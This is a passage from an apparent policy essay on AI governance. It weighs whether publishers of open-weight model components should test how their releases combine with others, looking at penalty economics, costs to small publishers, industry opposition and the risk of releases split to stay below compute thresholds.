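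where ε is the value of a good reputation for openness. With everything else fixed, demanding twice as much openness requires twice the penalty. If the penalty is too small, the generalist pays it and stays closed, so the rule imposes a cost without making anything more open. If the penalty and threshold are both too high, it withdraws the model altogether. Between these extremes, a rule can benefit both companies when the original model is weak. When it is strong, the rule mostly transfers value from the generalist to the specialist.

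Qiu and colleagues don't include the cost of testing combinations, but it is simple to add. If every open release costs the generalist an extra k for testing, k is added to the right side of the inequality, so it takes a larger penalty to make openness worthwhile for the generalist. A fixed testing cost for the specialist could make it drop out, but otherwise wouldn't change how much it improves the model at a given δ.

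These predictions depend on the strong assumptions that openness is a single number, revenue equals performance, and the specialist's costs rise with the square of the improvement. The model includes only two companies, neither of which combines models from several publishers, and it leaves out safety risks. It therefore gives a reason to keep testing costs low, but can't show whether the safety benefits of testing justify those costs.

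### Who should bear the burden

Someone who publishes an adapter today can't know which base models, encoders or merging methods will appear next year. A duty to foresee every combination would never end, because there is always another component to consider. In hindsight, almost any harmful combination can look foreseeable. A large company can hire testers and lawyers or keep its weights closed, but a student or hobbyist can't afford that help and might stop publishing.

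AI Frontiers similarly complains that rules for frontier models can expose open developers above a compute or cost threshold to "uncertain and indeterminate liability", while closed developers comply more easily because they control how people use their models. The complaint is even stronger for publishers of components, who may never learn which systems use them. AI Frontiers counts more than 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Llama and 160,000 of Qwen. Testing each in combination with ten others would take about 3.4 million tests, most of them on files that add almost nothing.

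Industry opposition to new restrictions is broad. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that more than 270 organisations had signed the July letter on open weights by 3 August. Signatories include Meta, IBM and Mozilla, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). The letter opposes restrictions in general, so that opposition would probably extend to a combination rule.

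One argument for covering combinations is that a rule that ignores them invites developers to split their releases. Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a developer could train a model, enlarge it, and train the added parts, keeping each round of training below a compute threshold even though the total exceeds it. Developers gain more by staying below a threshold when the duties above it are more burdensome.

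SiliconANGLE reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wants safety testing of sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed. If the tests covered only finished models, a developer could avoid them by publishing a model's components separately. Özcan and colleagues warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake, and that one company can publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

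The danger of splitting justifies duties for a developer that makes all the parts and knows how they fit together, but it doesn't justify requiring unrelated developers to foresee each other's work. The objection about endless duties defeats an open-ended duty but is much weaker against one limited to a list of ten partners and a fixed date. AI Frontiers accepts that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release and document how they considered "known and foreseeable risks". The remaining dispute is mainly about smaller publishers.

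The computing a publisher needs to test combinations depends on the component. Merging an adapter with ten others takes very little, though testing the results takes more. Repeating LLaVA-1.5's 26 hours of training for each of ten partners would take about 11 days on the same eight chips. A regulator could run the expensive tests itself and exempt kinds of component that have repeatedly added little capability. Exempting every small publisher would be riskier, because a small team can release an encoder that matters. When capability accumulates across many releases, there may be no publisher that has done anything a fair rule could punish, so a public body should pay to monitor the total.
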